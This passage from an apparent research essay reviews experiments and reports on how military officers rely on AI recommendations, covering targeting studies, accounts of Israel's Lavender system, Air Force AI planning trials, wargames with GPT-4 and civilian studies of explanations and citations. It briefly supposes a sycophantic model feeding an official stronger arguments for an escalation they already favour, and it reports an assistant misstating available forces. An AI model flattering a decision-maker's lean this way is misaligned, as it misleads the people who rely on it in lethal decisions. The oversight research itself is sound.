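The same difficulty affects the most hopeful result, that explanations reduced aversion. A reader who comments on Schneier's post describes these explanations as three points of source data shown with each strike scenario. Imagine that a system proposes 100 targets, of which 80 are valid and 20 are mistakes, and that explanations raise total approvals from 60 to 70:

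| | Valid targets approved | Mistaken targets approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Explanation helps officers tell targets apart | 68 | 2 | 70 |
| Explanation makes officers more willing in general | 56 | 14 | 70 |

Aversion falls equally in the last two rows, but one has seven times as many wrongful strikes as the other. The abstract mentions "more thoughtful evaluations", which is some evidence for the better outcome but doesn't establish it. To find out which outcome occurs, researchers would have to plant mistaken targets and measure approval of those separately. The same question arises in civilian research on explanations.

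Showing source data is safer than showing a model's written reasons, because an officer can check a location or an intercept against other records.

The same commenter says approval was higher among participants who desired vengeance, were male or were politically conservative. If that summary is accurate, approval varies with the person deciding as well as with what the screen shows.

### When people can look for themselves

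Advice should have less influence on people who can check it with their own eyes. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested this with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol and watched 12 short clips in which a stranger appeared. The rules allowed the trainee to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

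Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software puts around people and weapons. Neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees made the right decision.

The trainees had room to improve. In the sharper clips of one series, the published estimates imply that they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera. Most of their mistakes in that series must therefore have been shots at someone who was not a threat, and correct labels did not noticeably prevent these mistakes.

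The result is weakened by the researchers' warning to the trainees that labels could be wrong, which Dobos and colleagues suggest may have led the trainees to ignore the labels altogether. The experiment was also small. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that, for the same clips, correct labels could have had anywhere from about half to about twice the effect of wrong ones on the odds of a right decision. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

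*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports the opposite pattern in two simulations where civilians identified targets, heard a robot's opinion and could then change their minds. The robot's random advice cut their accuracy by about 20%. Participants whose first identification was wrong were less confident and changed it more readily.

They were also less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so the robot could more easily dissuade them from killing than persuade them to kill. This resembles the Israeli participants' reluctance when collateral damage was high. Both results suggest that people are more cautious about a machine's advice when following it could kill civilians.

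Participants' confidence in their own judgment may explain much of the disagreement between these experiments. A trainee who sees what a stranger is carrying has a reason to ignore a label, whether it is right or wrong, while someone who is unsure and cannot look again has little besides the advice on which to base a decision.

### Twenty seconds per target

Accounts from Gaza seem to contradict the finding of aversion. Lavender is an Israeli system that scores how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. Six intelligence officers described its use to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* quotes one who spent "20 seconds for each target" and felt that a human added only "a stamp of approval". According to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, the investigation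 found that personnel disregarded a false positive rate of 10%.

The Israeli military rejects this account. Responding to *NAZA*, a 2026 film about the bombing, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions, and that limits on acceptable civilian deaths never lead to automatic approval. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders chose to accept.

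Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. Much depends on whether anyone analysed each name further between the system's initial assessment and the strike. Six anonymous officers cannot establish how often that happened, and neither can a general statement from the military. Still, the officers' testimony is more direct evidence about real approvals than any survey.

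Lavender recommended 37,000 people as targets, according to Opinio Juris. Reviewing each one for 20 seconds would take one person about 206 hours, while ten minutes each would take more than 6,000 hours. Rushed reviews are therefore plausible, because an army that wants to get through the whole list quickly needs either many analysts or very short reviews.

Commanders and politicians also create the demand for more targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, in which Prime Minister Netanyahu heard that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and asked why it wasn't 5,000. By the 35th day, the army said it had attacked 15,000, or about 430 a day. When officers approve thousands of targets, a human signature on each one is weak evidence that anyone examined it carefully. Ben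 Daniel is a fierce critic of the war, but this argument about scale does not depend on that.

*AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports 5,500 American strikes in the first 11 days of the war with Iran and a commander's assurance that a human always makes the final decision. At a Washington hearing that September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

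Soldiers and officers can be averse to AI recommendations in an experiment and still approve them hastily in a war. Survey participants consider a few cases, know that researchers are watching, and have no superior waiting for more targets. Operators in a war may see dozens of recommendations a day, most of which appear to be right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a system whose accuracy is constant than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators may stop checking a system that errs one time in ten, even though its errors could kill many people who should not have been targeted.

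Hasty approval can also result from policy rather than from a bias in the operator. If commanders decide to accept a 10% error rate, an officer who approves each name in 20 seconds is following policy. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that an organisation is at fault when its procedures instruct personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, training operators to be more sceptical would do little to prevent hasty approval.

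Officers can be wary of a machine only if they know they are dealing with one. The participants in *Black Box Warfare* knew the source, and their reluctance depended on it. However, intelligence reports to Israel's senior leadership did not indicate whether human analysts or machines had produced the information, according to the NZ Herald.

### From targets to strategy

Lushenko asked more senior officers about higher-level decisions. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare mid-career and senior officers for strategic posts, took part in a survey experiment on trust in military AI. Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* reports that the experiment varied nine attributes of the technology, including how the military used it, for what outcome and with what oversight.

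In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) finds that officers were sceptical overall about teaming with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-peer adversary. Their trust depended on the AI's technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. They could also support adopting a system they did not trust.

This is the best sample for questions about strategic advice, but the experiment measured only attitudes. Officers described what would make them trust an AI and did not have to accept or refuse a recommendation. As in the lottery study, attitudes and decisions can differ. An officer who says that trust requires oversight may still approve a memo, assuming someone else has checked it.

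The experiments that measure decisions mostly use short advice about identification or targeting. Whether an aircraft is friendly has a definite answer, and the participant can usually look at the aircraft. An officer can't check in the same way whether a blockade will make a rival back down, and the answer may remain unclear even afterwards. A strategic memo also contains pages of argument, which could persuade an officer who would reject a one-line recommendation, or give that officer more claims to check. US Air Force trials in which officers plan with AI are closer to staff work, but nobody has published an experiment that gives officers a strategic memo recommending escalation, both with and without its reasons.

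Officers' scepticism about AI may not protect against escalation. In the targeting studies, accepting the machine's advice usually meant a strike, so doubts about the machine led to fewer strikes. In a crisis, the machine may recommend waiting, and doubting it could then lead to a strike. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own judgment instead.

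## What military planning trials measure and leave out

The US Air Force tests AI planning tools with working crews and publishes some of the results. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, are two-week trials in Las Vegas where software companies build tools alongside the people who will use them. The published results cover how fast the tools produce plans and how many of the plans would work, but not whether an officer notices when a plan won't work.

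### Thousands of options in an hour

In the DASH-2 experiment in summer 2025, six company teams and one military team built tools that choose the best available weapon for an identified target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools answered in under ten seconds, offered 30 times as many options as crews working alone, and were about as accurate as those crews. A general on the programme was more guarded in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI wrote ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the AI's plans were viable. The AI's errors were subtle, such as not picking the right kind of sensor for the weather.

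The two accounts are compatible if the human plans had about as many faults, but faults are harder to find among so many AI plans. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, the Department of War reports, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Even at 90%, 6,000 solutions would include 600 invalid ones, and an officer who spent a minute on each solution would need 100 hours to review them all. The officer would more likely look at a handful and trust the software to have put the good ones first.

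### 97% against 48%

DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The tasks included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. The official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the human plans. The tools took less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes.

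The Air Force scored the plans itself, and its public accounts leave out who the raters were, whether they knew which plans came from a machine, what counted as viable and how many plans they scored. The 97% is for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for human planners in general. The gap between the best tool and the best crew would probably be smaller.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them an hour for problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted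 the text into a form its software could use. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Weather had caused problems in DASH-2, but DASH-3 could not fully simulate it, so staff announced airfield closures and delays manually. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools now pick the right sensor in bad weather.

Even if the 97% figure were flawless, it would measure the quality of the plans, not how well officers review them. An officer who approved every plan without reading it would also be right 97% of the time, and one who read carefully could be right less often. Suppose a careful officer reviews 100 plans, catches half of the three bad ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the 97 good ones. The review stops one or two bad plans but also rejects about five good ones. That is well worth doing when a bad plan could start a war, but not when the plans route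 tanker aircraft.

One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that working with them increased her trust in the system. Judging whether that trust was appropriate would require data on how often crews accepted the bad plans and whether a good explanation led them to accept more. Some of that data may already exist, because DASH-2 ended with demonstrations that compared crews with and without the tools, and an Air Force research unit recorded the operators' performance and workload. The Air Force has released only general statements about what it found.

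### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools in a trial called MASH. One identified objects in incoming data, another matched them with available weapons or other capabilities, and the third generated courses of action. An air battle manager said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that his team now had time for five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. Ohlund said data analysis was continuing, and the article gives no accuracy figures.

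Errors accumulate when tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time, independently, and nobody corrects mistakes, all three are right about 91% of the time. The Air Force's model of planning has 13 steps, and at the same rate only about 67% of plans would have no errors. An officer who sees only the final course of action may have no sign that the first tool misidentified a fishing boat as a missile boat.

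The next DASH, in July 2026, put a Space Force officer in charge of the crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that showed vendors and operators how each trial was going in real time. It also quotes the lead researcher's finding that a well-designed tool can free up an operator's attention, but it gives no viability figures. Ohlund wants future experiments to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those would be closer to what senior officials face, but raters would find it much harder to identify bad plans.

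### Two councils in the Taiwan Strait

George Mason University's National Security Institute tested decisions at that higher level in December 2023. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the test scenario, in which an American destroyer breaks down near Taiwan and Chinese ships surround it. Nine people played the deputies on a US National Security Council committee, and GPT-4 played the same nine roles on a second committee. Institute staff played China and responded to each committee separately over three turns.

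The human committee was more aggressive than GPT-4. It authorised lethal force to reach the destroyer if nothing else worked, ordered a cyber operation against Chinese jamming, and sent warships to escort merchant vessels through the blockade. GPT-4 told the fleet to act only in defence and concentrated on diplomacy. China backed down when it faced the human committee, but it invaded two small Taiwanese islands and kept up the blockade when it faced GPT-4.

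This was one game, and the China team, made up of Americans, was not fully separated from the human committee's discussions. The game is weak evidence that restraint encourages attack, but it illustrates why a low escalation score doesn't prove that advice is good.

Neither committee advised the other. Under the game's rules, the president adopted whatever each committee recommended, so nobody had to decide whether to believe GPT-4. Afterwards, the human players said they would have considered, and often adopted, some of its ideas, such as evacuation plans and a campaign against Chinese propaganda. Those suggestions are easy to accept, and the players were guessing how they would have acted.

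*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the institute's later game, in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. Again, the model was not an adviser, but its prompt did require a rationale of two or three sentences each turn. The rationales mostly described what a move achieved rather than why the model preferred it to the alternatives. Wolfe attributes this to the prompt, which never asked about alternatives.

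### Games in which people received a model's advice

In July 2025, instructors at the US Army War College watched a team of officers on a staff course ask Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o, for help in a war game set in the Pacific. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the system's plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. The team built on it for 30 minutes before noticing the flaw, and even then one member objected, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

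In one trial, student strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI model's first recommendation. The trial had no comparison group working without the model, so we can't tell whether the students moderated its advice or were less aggressive from the start. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

The Army's Command and General Staff College used language models in a November 2025 wargame. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the models increased throughput and deepened discussion of doctrine. In 2026, crews in the Air Force trials received machine-generated options. No published game from that year appears to have given players a model's recommendations in a political crisis and measured how often they followed bad ones.

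In experimental wargaming, researchers simplify a game, change one feature such as the presence of AI decision support, and repeat it dozens or hundreds of times (Rautenbach 2025, *Play to prevent*). CSIS ran a randomised game in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports no significant difference between the groups in their first response to the crisis. However, neither group received advice from an AI; they differed in what they knew about the rival's AI. With about 15 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only very large effects, such as a rise from 20% to 70%.

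In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) varied whether participants had an AI adviser. Ten employees of a defence company, none with military experience, protected a simulated site from intruders and other threats. Each played four rounds, with few or many threats and with or without an assistant built on OpenAI models. In the busy rounds, participants investigated 84% of threats without the assistant and 67% with it, but resolved about 42% either way.

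Eye tracking suggests why the assistant did harm in the busy rounds. Participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at its text, which left less time for the map. They asked it only about one substantial question per round. When someone asked whether more armed units were available, it said yes, although there was only one. But the researchers found most of its suggestions credible, so it did harm mainly by taking up attention. Ten civilians are too few to settle much, but a DASH-style score for plan quality would not have measured this distraction.

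### The missing experiment

None of these trials separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of its rationale. An experiment that did could base its scenario on the ship incident. Each officer would read a ten-page file about a suspicious cargo and choose whether to let the ship pass, shadow it, request an inspection or board it by force. The right choice would depend on one page, a port inspection record, which would show harmless cargo in half of the files and, in the rest, broken seals and a missing container that justify boarding. Using both versions would prevent officers who always choose restraint from getting a perfect score. A panel of experts would agree on the right answers beforehand.

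Each officer then receives a recommendation that is right or wrong, appears alone or with a one-page rationale, and is attributed to an AI adviser or a human analyst, which makes eight groups. The text is the same under either name, and the researchers reveal this afterwards. Every fact in the rationale must also be in the file, because otherwise the officers who read the rationale would know more than those who didn't. A ninth group receives no advice, because some officers would board a harmless ship without being advised to.

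| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Following wrong escalatory advice | Share of officers wrongly advised to board who order the boarding |
| Following right advice | Share of officers given the right recommendation who choose it |
| Discrimination | Share following right advice minus share following wrong advice |
| Escalation shift | Difference from the no-advice group in the average forcefulness of the choice |
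| Checking | Share of officers who open the inspection record after reading the advice |
| Confidence | How sure officers are, compared with how often they are right |

The most important measure for judging a rationale is discrimination, the difference between how often officers follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. A rationale could raise both rates by the same amount, as the explanations did in the Israeli strike experiments, and leave discrimination unchanged.

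Studies of advice usually ask participants for their own judgment before showing them the advice. That has a drawback here, because people who have committed themselves to an answer may resist any advice, as the West Point cadets seem to have done. Skipping this step and using the group that gets no advice as the comparison would be safer.

### How many officers it would take

Take the main comparison, between officers who receive a wrong recommendation to board with a rationale and those who receive it alone. If the rationale raises the share who follow it from 20% to 30%, the number needed in each arm, meaning each group in the comparison, is:

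n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The middle term measures how much individual choices vary. Because the size of the effect is squared, detecting a rise of 5 points instead of 10 would take about four times as many people.

The two arms need 580 officers, half of whom would see the AI's name and half the analyst's. Testing right advice in the same way doubles the total to 1,160, not counting the no-advice group. Testing whether a rationale matters more when it comes from an AI needs even more people. If the rationale adds 10 points for the AI and nothing for the analyst, detecting the difference takes about 540 people in each of four groups, or nearly 2,200 in all, for wrong advice alone.

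No published game with senior officials comes close to 580 participants. The George Mason game had nine human deputies and 15 attachés, and the CSIS game had 29 players. The US–China wargame in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) had recruited 107 national security experts by March 2024. The United States has fewer than a thousand serving generals and admirals, so 580 would be more than half of them. With 50 officials per arm, researchers could reliably detect an increase from 20% only if it reached about 45%.

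Presenting several cases to each officer would reduce the number of officers needed. If one person's answers correlate at 0.3, giving each officer four wrong recommendations lowers the requirement from 290 officers per arm to about 140. But officers who catch one planted error will look for the next, so researchers would have to mix in plenty of good advice. That could bring the total to a dozen cases, which a busy general may not sit through.

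Mid-career officers at war colleges are the most defensible substitute for senior officials. They do the staff work that reaches those officials, so they are the right people to study for the earlier hand-offs and a reasonable substitute at the last one. Researchers could recruit several classes over a few years if they kept the text of the advice fixed while the models changed. They could then test a smaller group of retired ambassadors, generals and deputies to see whether senior people respond very differently. The Israeli targeting experiments, with 2,015 participants, show that armed forces can supply large samples when they cooperate.

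Existing exercises are another source of participants. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* urges the Pentagon to compare staffs with and without AI tools in every major wargame that uses them. Scale AI sells such tools, but the proposal is sound. The organisers would also have to plant wrong advice, or they would learn only whether the tools help on average. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists a report of a new Pentagon battlefield test for generals. That test would reach the right people, but officers whose careers depend on the result may check advice far more carefully than they would at work.

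Testing teams takes even more participants, because five officers who reach one decision together count as one observation. A trial with 580 such teams would require 2,900 people. Testing individuals takes fewer people but could give the wrong answer about groups. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites a foreign-policy experiment in which groups initially thought an adversary more resolved than individuals did, then revised their judgments less when given new information. A group that started from a bad memo might therefore be slower to abandon it than an individual would.

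Members of the public are easy to recruit and useful for testing whether the file is clear. Their error rates would not carry over to officers, since wrong advice misled young adults about twice as often as it misled West Point cadets. Simulated participants are cheaper still, but Cohen (2026) doubts in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decisions could capture how strange people are. A more specific objection is that this experiment tests whether people see through a model's prose, and a simulated officer would be a language model judging text that a language model wrote. Simulations could help researchers find confusing wording before officers take part, but simulated participants should not count toward the 580.

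## How the format of advice affects reliance

Nobody has tested how the format of advice affects officers' reliance on it, but researchers have run simpler experiments with civilians. They showed people a machine's answer to a quiz question, a logic puzzle or a fact-checking task and varied what came with it. These experiments cover the final step, when someone reads the advice and decides. Participants usually had only a few dollars at stake, so the direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to officials than its size.

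### Why explanations can raise trust without raising accuracy

Careful readers can use an explanation to check the advice, which helps them tell good advice from bad. Busier readers take the presence of a fluent explanation as a sign of competence, so they accept more advice, both good and bad.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They only made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets someone verify the answer. A navigator can check whether a route drawn on a chart crosses a reef, but a forecast that a rival will back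 down can't be checked this way. Fok and Weld think most tasks are more like the forecast, whatever kind of explanation the AI gives.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of explanations and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

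| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The last column is the discrimination measure from the proposed experiment with officers. It starts below zero because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone improved discrimination by 16 points and reduced agreement with wrong answers, but adding an explanation reversed most of that reduction.

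Kim and colleagues found that three of their twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 70% of the time and with the other wrong ones 83% of the time. Better models will probably contradict themselves less often, leaving readers with fewer signs that an explanation is wrong.

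In 2026 experiments, explaining an AI's answer improved people's accuracy on one task but not on another. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy was 37% unaided, 50% once they saw the AI's answer, and 49% after a written explanation or a heatmap. Their confidence rose only after the explanation or heatmap, which didn't improve their accuracy. On questions from a law-school admission test, people who saw only ChatGPT-5's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its written explanation got 72.5%.

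Fok and Weld's argument fits this contrast, since everything needed to answer a law-school question is on the page. But the argument doesn't account for why explanations written by human experts raised accuracy to only 55.5%. Each group had 20 people, so the exact figures deserve little weight. A memo on a blockade resembles a law-school question because it sets out its premises and conclusions in good order, but an official can't check those premises by rereading the memo.

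### Deciding before reading

The simplest change in format is to have officials write down their own choice and a reason for it before they see the advice. They then have something to compare the advice with.

Order does matter. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment with AI summaries of online reviews. The summaries influenced people most when they came before the reviews. When they came afterwards, people often didn't revise their opinion at all. In a forecasting game described by Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 people made a forecast, received advice and forecast again. When two AI systems advised them, they kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first number:

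final forecast ≈ ⅓ × first forecast + ⅔ × AI advice

An official who puts the chance that a ship is carrying missile parts at 30%, and then hears 90% from both systems, would end up at about 70%. The game suggests that people still give their first judgment some weight after hearing the advice. But everyone in the game made a first forecast, so it does not show how much doing so protected them.

The drawback is that people also keep first judgments that are wrong. The West Point cadets seem to have kept too many of their first answers, and someone who has signed a written view has even more reason to defend it. A short private note is probably safer than a statement to the whole group.

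*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) explores a design in which the model builds on the user's own reasoning, which may well keep people thinking. But a sycophantic model would give an official who leans toward a blockade better arguments for one. The model should therefore not see the official's note of their own view.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Removing only the reasons from a memo would leave most of its influence in place, as the experiments on moral dilemmas showed. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes removing the recommendation instead. His "evaluative AI" gives people the evidence for and against each hypothesis and leaves the choice to them.

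Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version that measures each finding by its weight of evidence:

weight = log (chance of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the finding if it is false)

Suppose that 60% of ships smuggling weapons switch off their location transponders, and 15% of other ships do. A silent transponder is then four times as likely on a smuggler, so its weight, the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, is about +0.6. A clean port inspection that is ten times as likely for an honest ship has a weight of −1. If the two findings are independent, their weights add up to about −0.4, so together they count slightly against smuggling.

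Participants who received evidence in this form made more accurate decisions and relied on the machine less than those who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They also rejected good advice slightly more often than those who received a recommendation. Miller accepts that recommendations may remain the better choice for decisions made at scale. That would apply to routing tanker aircraft but not to a blockade. Getting the probabilities is a harder problem. There are records of smugglers' transponders, but there have been too few blockades to estimate how often a rival that moves its fleet is bluffing, and a language model asked for that probability will give one despite the lack of data.

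### A brief for the other side

Staffs that want to keep the recommendation can add a second brief arguing against it. A reader who sees a strong case on each side is less likely to think an argument is right because it is well written.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science and maths problems that most of them couldn't solve, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether an answer was right.

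| What came with the answer | Accepted when it was right | Accepted when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

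In Palod and colleagues' study, the full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the two-sided format did. People shown the summary also did better on both right and wrong answers than people shown nothing. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided format helped people tell the difference. The two-sided format made people more cautious, so they accepted the fewest wrong answers. With 25 people in each group, even the 11-point gap between two-sided and one-sided arguments could be due to chance.

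If the gap is real, whether the caution helps depends on how often the adviser is right. Compared with a one-sided argument, the two-sided format prevents 11.1 mistakes per 100 wrong answers and causes 6.3 per 100 right ones. These balance when the adviser is right about 64% of the time, and above that the one-sided argument leads to fewer mistakes. This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, which seems a modest ratio for an act of war, the two-sided format is better until the adviser is right about 95% of the time.

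*Adjust for Trust* (2025) suggests giving reasons for doubt only when a user's trust is high. A sceptical officer would then not have to read an extra page, but the software would have to estimate how much the officer trusts it.

### Links to the sources

Sources helped participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment, although 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. Some participants said that the mere presence of sources made them trust an answer more. The sources were all real and relevant, so trusting them unread did little harm. An adviser's links may be less reliable, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a review of the controlled studies, warns that citations can raise trust even when they support the claim only weakly.

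Checking citations corrects the undue trust they can create. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which some answers carried random citations. Once people had checked these citations, they trusted those answers no more than answers without citations. But only 42% of the people who saw citations checked any.

People seem much more likely to check evidence when it is close to the claim. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight public claims and put two evidence documents behind buttons in the same window. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Earlier studies with links to outside websites found click rates of 10% to 28%. The tasks differed, so the layout may not account for all of the gap, but it is the easiest explanation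 to act on.

Explanations discouraged checking. Of the people who saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also read an explanation. Those who read explanations didn't accept more wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations quoted the evidence and made misreadings easy to spot. Participants also tended to trust documents with statistics, even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources. An official reading an intelligence memo may not have access to the intercept behind a link, in which case the staff would have to say who has read it.

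### Probabilities, confidence and repeated runs

A model's internal confidence is often a better guide to whether its answer is right than the explanation it writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared three models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. They calculated internal confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

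The researchers then had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". In the trials where these words happened to match the models' internal confidence, readers were considerably better at judging whether the answers were correct. The readers' own answers to the questions did not improve, since knowing that a model is probably wrong isn't enough to know the right answer. An official who knew this about a model's answer could at least ask for more intelligence before acting.

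The evidence on showing the probabilities as numbers is mixed. On Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people who saw the probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for people who read its explanations, but the differences between formats fell just short of statistical significance. On the law-school questions, people shown probabilities did no better than people shown only the answer.

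It also matters whether the number refers to something that can be checked. An inspection can test "a 70% chance that the ship carries missile parts." But "70% confidence in a blockade" could refer to the cargo, the rival's reaction or the model's preference for blockades, so no later event would show whether it was right.

The share of repeated runs in which the model chooses each option is easier to define. The staff asks the model the same question many times, shuffling the options each time, and counts the answers. Five runs are too few, because an option the model picks 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of never appearing (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It takes about 100 runs to estimate a share to within 10 percentage points.

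In the closest experiment, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), showing people several responses at once had no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable they thought the model was. In interviews, people said they compared the responses for consistency, and some took disagreement as a sign of the model's breadth of knowledge. A staff would not want an official to interpret a split over a nuclear threat that way. Agreement can also mislead, since a model can give the same bad advice every time. The share of runs that give a recommendation shows how consistently the model gives it, but an official could easily read that share as the chance that the recommendation is right.

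### Fewer words, and a critic

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which answers were right. A short, neutral memo should therefore reduce some of its readers' unearned confidence with little other loss, as long as the cuts remove repetition and emphasis rather than sources or alternatives.

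When staffs tell the software what style to write in, the instruction might also change the recommendation, since Elbaum and Panter reduced escalation by adding a sentence to the prompt. It is safer to settle the recommendation first and have the software rewrite it in a separate step.

A critic model reviews the finished memo and argues against it. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) proposes prompting a model to challenge another AI's explanations, for example by naming the conditions under which they would fail. The critic should be a separate model, because GPT-4 produced more forceful arguments when the Boston consultants challenged it. But two models trained on much the same text may miss the same problems.

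The evidence for critics is thin and mostly consists of what people said about them. In the group experiment in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI devil's advocate made junior members feel less isolated, and one said that it "gave a little more power to minority opinions". That could help in a staff meeting where a captain doubts a memo that a general likes. The objections sometimes came at the wrong moment, and the researchers suspect that too many would overload a group and make it dislike the tool.

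If a critic objects to every plan, the fact that it objects is as uninformative as approval from an adviser that always agrees. Its specific objections are more useful, such as pointing out a second route into the port that the memo overlooked.

### What intelligence analysts already have to do

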